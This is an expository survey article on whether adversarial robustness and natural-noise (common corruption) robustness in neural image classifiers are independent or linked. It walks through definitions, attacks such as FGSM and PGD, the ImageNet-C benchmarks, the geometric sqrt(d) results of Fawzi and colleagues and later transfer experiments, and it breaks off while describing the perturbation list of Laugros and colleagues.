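# Whether adversarial robustness and natural-noise robustness are independent or synergistic in image classifiers

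## The two kinds of robustness and what "independent" could mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "frog" or "space shuttle". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They make few mistakes on clean photographs but many more on altered ones. Most of the research has studied two kinds of alteration. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier err. Resistance to such changes is called adversarial robustness. Natural noise, or common corruption, is any degradation that does not depend on the classifier, such as grain from a camera sensor, blur, fog or a loss of contrast. Resistance to it is called corruption robustness.

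Researchers disagree on whether the two have anything to do with each other, and four papers carry much of the argument. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that a classifier can withstand a good deal of random noise on an image while a far smaller, well-aimed change still defeats it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained networks for each kind of robustness, saw no overall gain in the other, and concluded that the two are independent. On the opposite side, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that nearby adversarial errors are what one should expect from a classifier that errs in noise, so that the two kinds of robustness ought to improve together. Li, Wang and colleagues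 (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, turned good performance under added noise into a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. (Citations to Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) refer to the preprint of the Gilmer paper, which lists its first two authors in the other order. The version with Gilmer first appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.)

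Whether adversarial and natural-noise robustness are independent or synergistic matters for how people build and test image classifiers. If they are synergistic, a quick test with random noise can reveal that a defence against attackers doesn't work. If they are independent, engineers need a separate solution for each. Official practice leans towards treating them separately. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 treats adversarial robustness as a matter of security and corruption robustness as a matter of safety.

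### Images as points, and the distance between them

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If every value is scaled to run from 0 to 1, all possible images of that size fill a cube in that space. A photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 150,528 coordinates at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

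A classifier divides this space into regions by computing a score for each class and returning the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the answer switches from one class to another. The error set $E$ contains every point that the classifier gets wrong. For an image that the classifier gets right, the nearest error lies just across the decision boundary, provided that the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Gilmer and colleagues assume throughout that changes are this small, so a corrupted picture of a frog still shows a frog.

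"Nearest" needs a ruler, and researchers use several. If $r$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its $p$-norm is

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line length, the $\ell_2$ norm. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the size of the largest single change, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Suppose an image has four values. Adding 0.03 to all four gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. Adding 0.06 to the first value alone gives 0.06 in both norms. The two changes are therefore the same size in the $\ell_2$ norm, but the second is twice as large in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

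The norms differ much more in thousands of dimensions. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10, the largest changes an attacker may make, as 8/255 (about 0.031) in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget but produces a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ budget. So saying that a network "is adversarially robust" means little without the norm and the budget.

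Natural noise is usually much larger than either budget. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its typical length in $n$ dimensions is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, this is 5.54, eleven times the customary $\ell_2$ budget. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 also gives a length of 5.54 if no value exceeds the maximum of 1, but the result looks nothing like grain. Length alone therefore doesn't identify the kind of change. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that common corruptions often exceed the norm limits that define adversarial perturbations, so results within those limits are hard to apply to the corruptions.

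### An average and a worst case

Gilmer and colleagues write both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which makes them easy to compare. Let $p$ be the distribution of clean images and $q$ a distribution of corrupted ones, for instance clean images plus Gaussian noise of a stated strength. Corruption robustness is

$$P_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,],$$

the probability that a random corrupted image gets the right answer. For adversarial robustness, let $d(x,E)$ be the distance from a clean image $x$ to the nearest point in the error set. Then adversarial robustness at budget $\epsilon$ is

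$$P_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x,E) > \epsilon\,],$$

the share of clean images with no error within distance $\epsilon$.

Corruption robustness is an average over perturbations, while adversarial robustness is a worst case. If a classifier gets one in a hundred noisy copies of each test image wrong, its corruption robustness is 99%. If every test image also has at least one error within $\epsilon$, its adversarial robustness is zero. The two can differ this much because corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise falls in the error set, and adversarial robustness depends on how close the error set is to each image.

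Other papers use variants of these definitions, and the differences cause problems later. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) averages over many types of corruption, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Fawzi and colleagues use distances instead of probabilities. They define adversarial robustness at an image as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, and robustness to random noise as the distance to a label change in a randomly chosen direction. Laugros and colleagues use a "robustness score", which is accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

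Adversarial robustness is also harder to measure than corruption robustness, which only requires drawing corrupted images and counting the mistakes. Measuring adversarial robustness requires a search for errors, and a failed search doesn't prove that there are none, because a better attack might have succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method for it stays fast as networks grow. Figures from attacks therefore overestimate robustness, while a certified radius, a distance within which the classifier's answer provably cannot change, underestimates it.

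### Attacks and training methods

Training a network means adjusting its internal weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that rises as the network's output for image $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which to push. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pushes every value by the full budget in a single step:

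$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a faint change can do damage. The model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and each pixel value changes by $\epsilon$ with the same sign as its weight, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $n = 3{,}072$, that is about $96m$, as much as moving one pixel value of average weight by 96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their expected effect on the output is zero.

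Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside $S$ to the closest point in it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the attack from many random points in the allowed region and found that the runs ended at similar losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be. However, its strength also depends on its settings. The PGD of Laugros and colleagues takes $n$ steps of size $\epsilon/n$ from the clean image, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Gilmer and colleagues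 took 100 steps of size $\epsilon/25$, which add up to four times the budget and so leave room to change direction along the way.

Both methods need the gradient of the network under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and typically computes the perturbation on a different network, because images that fool one network often fool another. Black-box attacks are weaker. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box attacks. Newer tools include AutoAttack and Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradient. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing networks against corruptions, lists both under adversarial robustness and treats corruption robustness as a separate topic.

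Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network (the inner maximum) and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images (the outer minimum). The perturbations therefore change as the network trains.

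Gaussian augmentation is simpler, since the noise does not depend on the network. For each training image, Gilmer and colleagues pick a noise strength $\sigma$ at random between zero and a fixed maximum, add Gaussian noise of that strength, and train on the result. Gaussian augmentation is a form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered images to the training set.

### The benchmarks for natural noise

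Most measurements of corruption robustness use ImageNet-C or the smaller CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made both by applying 15 types of computer-generated corruption to the standard test images.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

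Each type comes at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test set. So the "natural" noise in this literature is mostly simulated. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra types, one per group, for tuning. Some researchers include these in the CIFAR version and count 19 types, as *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) does. Two papers that report an average on CIFAR-10-C may therefore be averaging over different sets of corruptions.

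Researchers usually summarize results with the mean corruption error. For each corruption type, they divide the classifier's total error over the five severities by that of AlexNet, an older network, and then average these ratios over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7% on ImageNet-C, or roughly three-quarters of AlexNet's errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. Gaussian augmentation partly conflicts with that request because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 types, and Gilmer and colleagues left it out when they reported overall scores.

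### Four claims under one word

In statistics, two quantities are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Hardly anybody in this debate tests for that. People use "independent" to make at least four claims, and a person can accept some and reject the rest without contradiction.

The weakest meaning of "independent" is that there is a gap, meaning that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other. A single model is enough to prove this, and examples are easy to find. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports vision transformers, a current type of network, with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and low adversarial robustness. Two quantities can have a gap between them and still be closely related. If the random noise needed to cause an error were exactly fifty times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation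 in every classifier, the gap would be huge, but anyone who measured one length could calculate the other.

The two kinds of robustness are correlated if, across many models, those that score higher on one tend to score higher (or lower) on the other. Testing this requires both scores for a varied set of models, and some control for clean accuracy, which can raise or lower a corruption score by itself. In the same 2025 experiment, narrowing a bottleneck inside the network to a fifth of its widest setting reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low throughout. The lack of a matching drop in adversarial robustness is not good evidence against a correlation, because none of these models had much of it to lose.

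The two kinds of robustness could also be linked by transfer, the effect that training for one has on the other. Measuring it requires training the same network twice, with one ingredient changed, and testing both copies for the robustness that the ingredient did not target. Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network got 89.4% of FGSM images wrong, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, which is almost no transfer. The experiment used one kind of network on an easy dataset and tested only whether noise training helps against attacks. Transfer could easily occur in only one direction, or for only some kinds of natural noise, such as grain but not fog.

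Transfer is also the least settled question in the literature. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found "currently no agreement" on whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions. In 2023, Siedel and colleagues summarized earlier work as showing that the two kinds of robustness transfer to each other only to a limited extent. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) revisits a finding that adversarial training can harm performance when the test and training data have different distributions, and presents counterexamples at smaller perturbation budgets.

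The strongest claim is implication, meaning that one kind of robustness mathematically bounds the other. Supporting it requires a theorem and a check that real networks meet the theorem's conditions. Trivially, if no error lies within distance $\epsilon$ of an image, noise that stays within $\epsilon$ cannot cause one. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, however, this covers Gaussian noise only up to a $\sigma$ of about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps out of 255, which is too faint to matter much in practice. More useful theorems cover larger noise or derive adversarial robustness from noise robustness, but they need assumptions about the shape of the decision boundary, the type of noise or the way the classifier is used.

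The four papers do not all address the same claim. Laugros and colleagues tested transfer but called it correlation: they consider two robustnesses correlated when making a network more robust to one perturbation also makes it more robust to the other. Gilmer and colleagues combine an implication about Gaussian noise with transfer experiments on a wider range of corruptions. Li and colleagues' implication holds for a classifier that adds noise to its input at test time, and they say that training for noise robustness does not yield adversarial robustness on its own.

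The 2016 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues quantifies the ratio between the two distances, so it proves both a gap between them and an implication from one to the other. This is why Laugros and colleagues can cite it as proof that a network can be robust to random noise and still vulnerable to attack, while Gilmer and colleagues cite it as an earlier account of the link they defend. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the relation to further types of noise.

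## The geometric argument for a gap between random and worst-case noise

According to a 2016 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, random noise in an image with $d$ coordinates typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. The argument is short for a linear classifier, but it is harder to show when it applies to neural networks, whose decision boundaries curve.

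### One search in more or fewer directions

Fawzi and colleagues treat random noise and adversarial perturbations as two ends of one scale. Choose $m$ directions at random and let $S$ be the subspace of all perturbations that combine them. Then look for the shortest perturbation in $S$ that changes the label $\hat{k}$ of an image $x_0$:

$$r_S^* = \underset{r \in S}{\arg\min}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_0 + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_0).$$

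When $m = 1$, the search is limited to a single random line, so the length of $r_S^*$ measures robustness to random noise. When $m = d$, the search covers the whole space and returns the worst-case perturbation $r^*$. Fawzi and colleagues call the cases in between semi-random noise, because the subspace is random but an attacker picks the most damaging perturbation inside it.

### Why the ratio is $\sqrt{d/m}$ for a linear classifier

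A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let $z$ be the weights of a rival class minus those of the current label, and let $g$ be the current label's lead in score at $x_0$. A perturbation $r$ cuts the lead by $z \cdot r$, so the label changes once $z \cdot r$ reaches $g$. The shortest route is straight along $z$, over a distance of $g/\|z\|_2$. If the perturbation has to stay in $S$, only the part of $z$ that lies in $S$ helps. Call that part $P_S z$, the projection of $z$ onto $S$. The distance is now $g/\|P_S z\|_2$, and the lead cancels out of the ratio:

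$$\frac{\|r_S^*\|_2}{\|r^*\|_2} = \frac{\|z\|_2}{\|P_S z\|_2}.$$

The ratio therefore depends on how much of $z$'s length remains after projection onto a random subspace. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is the same, up to a rotation, as projecting a random vector onto a fixed subspace. We can therefore take a random vector of length 1 and keep its first $m$ coordinates. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$, and the first $m$ add up to $m/d$ on average. The projection's length is about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the ratio is about $\sqrt{d/m}$.

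Theorem 1 of the paper adds error bars. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes and any small probability $\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2 \;\le\; \|r_S^*\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2$$

with probability above $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$, where

$$\zeta_1 = \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \left(\max\left(\tfrac{1}{e}\delta^{2/m},\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

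Neither constant depends on $d$, and both approach 1 as $m$ grows. With $\delta = 0.05$, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when $m$ is at least 250. The table gives the theorem's ranges for a photograph with $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$, again with $\delta = 0.05$. For a single pair of classes, these ranges hold with at least 90% probability.

| Dimension $m$ of the subspace | $\sqrt{d/m}$ | Range for the ratio |
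|---|---|---|
| 1 (random noise) | 388 | 120 to 12,800 |
| 10 | 123 | 75 to 273 |
| 1,505 (1% of $d$) | 10 | 9.6 to 10.5 |
| 150,528 (worst case) | 1 | exactly 1 |

At $m = 1$, the top of the range is about a hundred times the bottom. A better proof could not narrow it much, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. Along about half of all random directions, the boundary is more than $1.5\sqrt{d}$ times the worst-case distance away, and along one in twenty it is more than $16\sqrt{d}$ times that distance away. The "$\sqrt{d}$ law" therefore gives the right order of magnitude for random noise but does not precisely predict any one draw. The guarantee is weaker still with more classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\delta$ is below 1/2,002, and a smaller $\delta$ widens the range.

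The row for 1% of $d$ is the most worrying in practice. An attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one. Fawzi and colleagues note that people may not notice a change of that size in a complex image.

### When the boundary curves

For neural networks, Fawzi and colleagues need to measure how sharply the boundary between two classes bends. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and they keep the smaller of the two radii. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary is $q$, and the curvature is $\kappa = 1/q$. A flat boundary allows balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. A boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$.

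Theorem 2 extends the result to a curved boundary between the current label and a rival class $k$, provided that

$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $r^k$ is the shortest perturbation that gives class $k$ the higher score. Under this condition, curvature can lower the bottom of the range by at most a factor of 0.875 and raise the top by at most a factor of 1.45. Corollary 1 covers many classes at once. It requires the condition only for rival classes near enough to matter, and only for boundaries between pairs of classes. The sharp corners where three classes meet therefore don't count.

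The condition is mild for large subspaces and extremely strict for small ones. For the photograph with $m$ at 1% of $d$, the balls need a radius of about 550 times the worst-case distance. For purely random noise ($m = 1$), the large value of $\zeta_2$ raises the required radius to about 800 million times that distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still follow the law. But for $m = 1$, the evidence that real networks follow the law has to come from measurements.

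### Measurements on neural networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested two versions of LeNet, a small early network, one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, along with the larger VGG-F and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace and searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation inside it and in the whole space. They divided the ratio of the first length to the second by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a result of 1 would match the law exactly. The averages all fell between 1.00 and 1.10 for $m$ from $d/4$ down to $d/100$. At $d/100$, the standard deviation was 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for the two ImageNet networks.

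This is close agreement for such different networks, but the experiment did not test purely random noise, where $m = 1$. Its smallest subspaces, at a hundredth of $d$, had about 8 dimensions on MNIST, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 1,505 on ImageNet. For $m = 1$, the paper shows only one example, a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" after random noise, after semi-random noise with $m = 10$ and after a worst-case perturbation. The random noise is plainly visible, and the semi-random noise is much fainter. Another demonstration used a subspace made of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with $d/m = 228$. A mixture of these words changed the label to "pineapple", yet the altered photograph looked the same as the original. That subspace was not random, which suggests that the law can also hold for some structured subspaces.

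The evidence on curvature is weaker. Fawzi and colleagues considered $\kappa$ too hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary, each containing the worst-case perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where two of them met. In one setting, the curvature of the drawn lines was low enough to satisfy the condition of Corollary 1 for $m$ at a thousandth of $d$. But a two-dimensional section can miss curvature in other directions.

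Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found such bends on many sides of an image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the nearest error, then for the nearest error at right angles to the first, and so on. If the boundaries were flat, a ten-class network would have only nine boundaries facing each image, and the search would run out of errors after nine steps. They continued to 50 directions, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly. For ordinarily trained networks, the perturbations did not become noticeable until after the fiftieth direction.

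They also found notably less curvature in random subspaces than in subspaces built from adversarial directions. This helps explain how the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law can hold for random subspaces even though the boundary as a whole isn't flat. It also means that a section along a random direction, like those in the 2016 paper, tends to look straighter than the boundary is. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, and training method mattered much more than network design or accuracy. If the flattening outweighs the greater distance, then by the logic of Theorem 2 the law should describe adversarially trained networks at least as well as ordinary ones.

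### Other kinds of random noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi covered the missing case, $m = 1$. They measured the noise length at which a stated share of random draws changes the label. They also replaced the curvature condition with a local one, which requires the boundary to fit between two parallel planes near its closest point to the image. This condition allows for kinks, which most neural networks have because they are built from piecewise linear functions.

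For noise drawn evenly from all perturbations up to a given $p$-norm, the ratio of random to worst-case size, both in that norm, is of the order

$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p'} = 1,$$

where $w$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary. With $p = 2$ this is $\sqrt{d}$ again. With $p = \infty$ it is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which depends on the classifier. If the classifier relies on a single pixel value, the ratio is of order 1 and the gap disappears. If $w$ points in a random direction, the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$.

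They tested the prediction on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet images and many values of $p$, using the noise length at which 1.5% of noisy copies get a different label. They had fitted the one free constant, 0.72, on a linear classifier of MNIST digits, and it worked for VGG-19 without adjustment. For $p = 2$, their estimate is about $0.51\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 200 for a photograph. This is lower than 388 mostly because the noise needs to change the label only 1.5% of the time.

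The same formula predicts how coarsely one can round an image's brightness values before the label changes. A photograph should keep its label when reduced from 256 levels to 8, even if an attacker could change that label by shifting each value by about a tenth of one brightness level. Tests on 8,000 ImageNet images roughly matched the prediction, and most images kept their label at about 8 levels.

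For Gaussian noise whose strength varies or is correlated across pixels, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with fixed trace, the ratio is of the order $\|w\|_2/\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2$. If the noise varies along only $k$ of the $d$ directions and $w$ lies entirely within them, the ratio drops to about $\sqrt{k}$, and fairly weak noise causes errors. If $w$ lies entirely outside those directions, the noise never moves an image across a flat boundary. The ratio is about $\sqrt{d}$ when the directions of the noise are unrelated to $w$.

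Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi tested this on 30,000 images by adding noise only to nearly white pixels. The ratio mostly stayed between the predicted $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, but it rose above that range for images with a lot of white. They suspect this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's direction is not random with respect to those pixels.

### A large gap with a fixed ratio

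Together, the two papers establish the gap for added random noise. Laugros and colleagues cite them for this result but note that this earlier work covers only a few specific perturbations.

Because the ratio between the two distances is fixed, training that doubles an image's worst-case $\ell_2$ distance also doubles its typical random-noise distance, provided the boundary stays about as flat as the law requires. Applied to training, the law therefore suggests synergy, at least between robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks and robustness to Gaussian noise. Fawzi and colleagues never claim that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their abstract describes bounds that change smoothly from the worst case to random noise, and they advise engineers to control the curvature of the boundary.

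The link is looser for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which Laugros and colleagues used. For a linear classifier with lead $g$, the worst-case distance is $g/\|w\|_1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $g/\|w\|_2$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, and only the $\ell_2$ distance determines the Gaussian distance. Training that concentrates $w$ on fewer pixels can lower $\|w\|_1$ while $\|w\|_2$ stays the same, which makes the classifier harder to attack in $\ell_\infty$ but no more robust to Gaussian noise.

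The theorems predict very little about fog, blur or loss of contrast, which neither paper tested. These corruptions change an image in a systematic direction rather than a random one, and that direction may or may not align with what the classifier relies on.

### How rarely random noise finds a nearby error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how often random noise of a given size crosses the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise is a random point in a ball whose radius is $c$ times the worst-case distance. Then the probability of crossing is at most

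$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, random noise ten times as long as the worst-case perturbation crosses the decision boundary less than once in ten million draws. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is a hopelessly inefficient way to look for adversarial weaknesses. Their conclusion holds when $c$, the ratio of the noise's length to the worst-case perturbation's, is a small fixed number. At $c = \sqrt{d}$, or about 55 on CIFAR-10, roughly one draw in six crosses the boundary, so testing with strong enough noise can reveal a nearby boundary in a handful of draws.

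Their experiments show the gap in practice. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in three small datasets, attacked each image along the gradient, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations on every vulnerable image, meaning one for which the attack had worked. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over neighbouring pairs of classes. The attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. At least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the label for 0.17% of the vulnerable images at twice the length of the attack, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, random noise at ten times the length succeeded on 2.5% of vulnerable images for ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG-19.

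These shares are small, but they are far larger than they should be if the boundary were flat. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 draws at ten times the true worst-case distance should then succeed on no more than 0.02% of images, but the observed share was 41%. The attack probably explains part of the difference. It computed the gradient once and searched only along that line, which gives an upper limit on the worst-case distance, so the noise may have been well over ten times the true distance. Boundaries that bend towards the image could account for the rest.

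Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which the gap seems to vanish, although the $\sqrt{d}$ law still holds. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball with no margin between them, and random noise of fixed length changes labels at a steady rate regardless of the number of dimensions. They infer that a margin between the data and the boundary hides adversarial weaknesses from random tests. The law still holds because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face. The typical worst-case distance therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, while the random noise needed to change a label stays about the same length.

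They also tested transfer by adding random noise to every CIFAR-10 training image. The networks stayed about as vulnerable as before, and the stronger noise cut their accuracy. With the weakest noise, up to 0.1 per pixel value, the average successful attack became smaller in all nine pairs of classes they reported. For aeroplanes versus cars, it fell from 1.25 to 0.69 on test images. One reason for caution is that these networks trained only on noisy images, while the attacks started from clean ones. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this mismatch by varying the noise strength from zero upwards.

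### Measures between the average and the worst case

Semi-random noise lies between random and worst-case noise because it limits where the attacker can search. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead allows every perturbation within the budget but requires the model to resist only most of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in linear regression with Gaussian data, the added error from resisting all but a fixed share of perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, however small that share is, whereas the added error from resisting every perturbation does not. The model predicts a number instead of a class, but the geometry is the same. In high dimensions, a typical perturbation of fixed length has almost no component along the one direction that changes the prediction.

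Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a sliding scale. They take the loss over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget, raise it to a power $q$, average it and take the $q$-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$ this is the average loss under random noise. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst case counts. For large $q$, random sampling misses the rare high losses, so Rice and colleagues used a sampler that follows the gradient towards them. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $q = 1{,}000$, random sampling estimated the measure at 1.2 and the guided sampler at 5.0, while a PGD attack reached 18.1. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value, where lower is better.

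| Training | $q=1$ (average) | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Noise training lowered the loss at every point on the scale, including the worst case, but the worst-case loss remained very high. Adversarial training nearly removed the difference between average and worst case, but its average loss was higher than that of either of the other networks. The more robust of these two networks depends on $q$, and the order switches somewhere between 10 and 100. Since these are losses, not accuracies, part of the adversarially trained network's high average probably reflects poorer performance on clean images.

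The trade-off varies by dataset. On MNIST, an easy dataset, the adversarially trained network had a slightly lower average loss than the ordinary one, 0.039 against 0.043. Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks directly on intermediate values of $q$. Compared with training on random noise, training at $q = 1{,}000$ with the guided sampler lowered both the average loss, from 0.032 to 0.024, and the loss under attack, from 7.4 to 1.6. The same training was much harder on CIFAR-10 because it needs many samples for each image.

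## Experiments that found no transfer

The theorems on random noise do not cover changes such as fading or tilting a photograph. Laugros and colleagues tested transfer by experiment. They trained one network on ten kinds of "common perturbation", their name for natural noise, and four others on attacks. They then tested the first network on attacks and the other four on common perturbations.

### Choosing ten perturbations

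Adversarial training is slow, so Laugros and colleagues worked with a reduced version of ImageNet. They merged groups of its classes into five super-classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish) with 10,000 images each. Their published results are for ResNet-18, but they report reaching the same conclusions with the larger ResNet-50. The standard network, trained only on clean images, had a clean accuracy of 83%.

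Each attacked image, in training and in testing, had a perturbation size drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, which is half as wide, the range is 0.005 to 0.05, or about 1.3 to 12.8 brightness steps out of 255. The customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8 steps falls inside this range.

The list of natural perturbations began with 17 candidates, drawn from earlier papers and from uses such as video surveillance, production lines and autonomous driving. Three criteria shaped it:

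- **Completeness.** The list should cover most of what a deployed camera encounters, including rotations, translations and obstructions, which ImageNet-C leaves out.
- **Virulence.** A perturbation has to do some harm. JPEG compression and quantization (coarser rounding of pixel values) dropped out because the standard network kept more than 97% of its accuracy on both.
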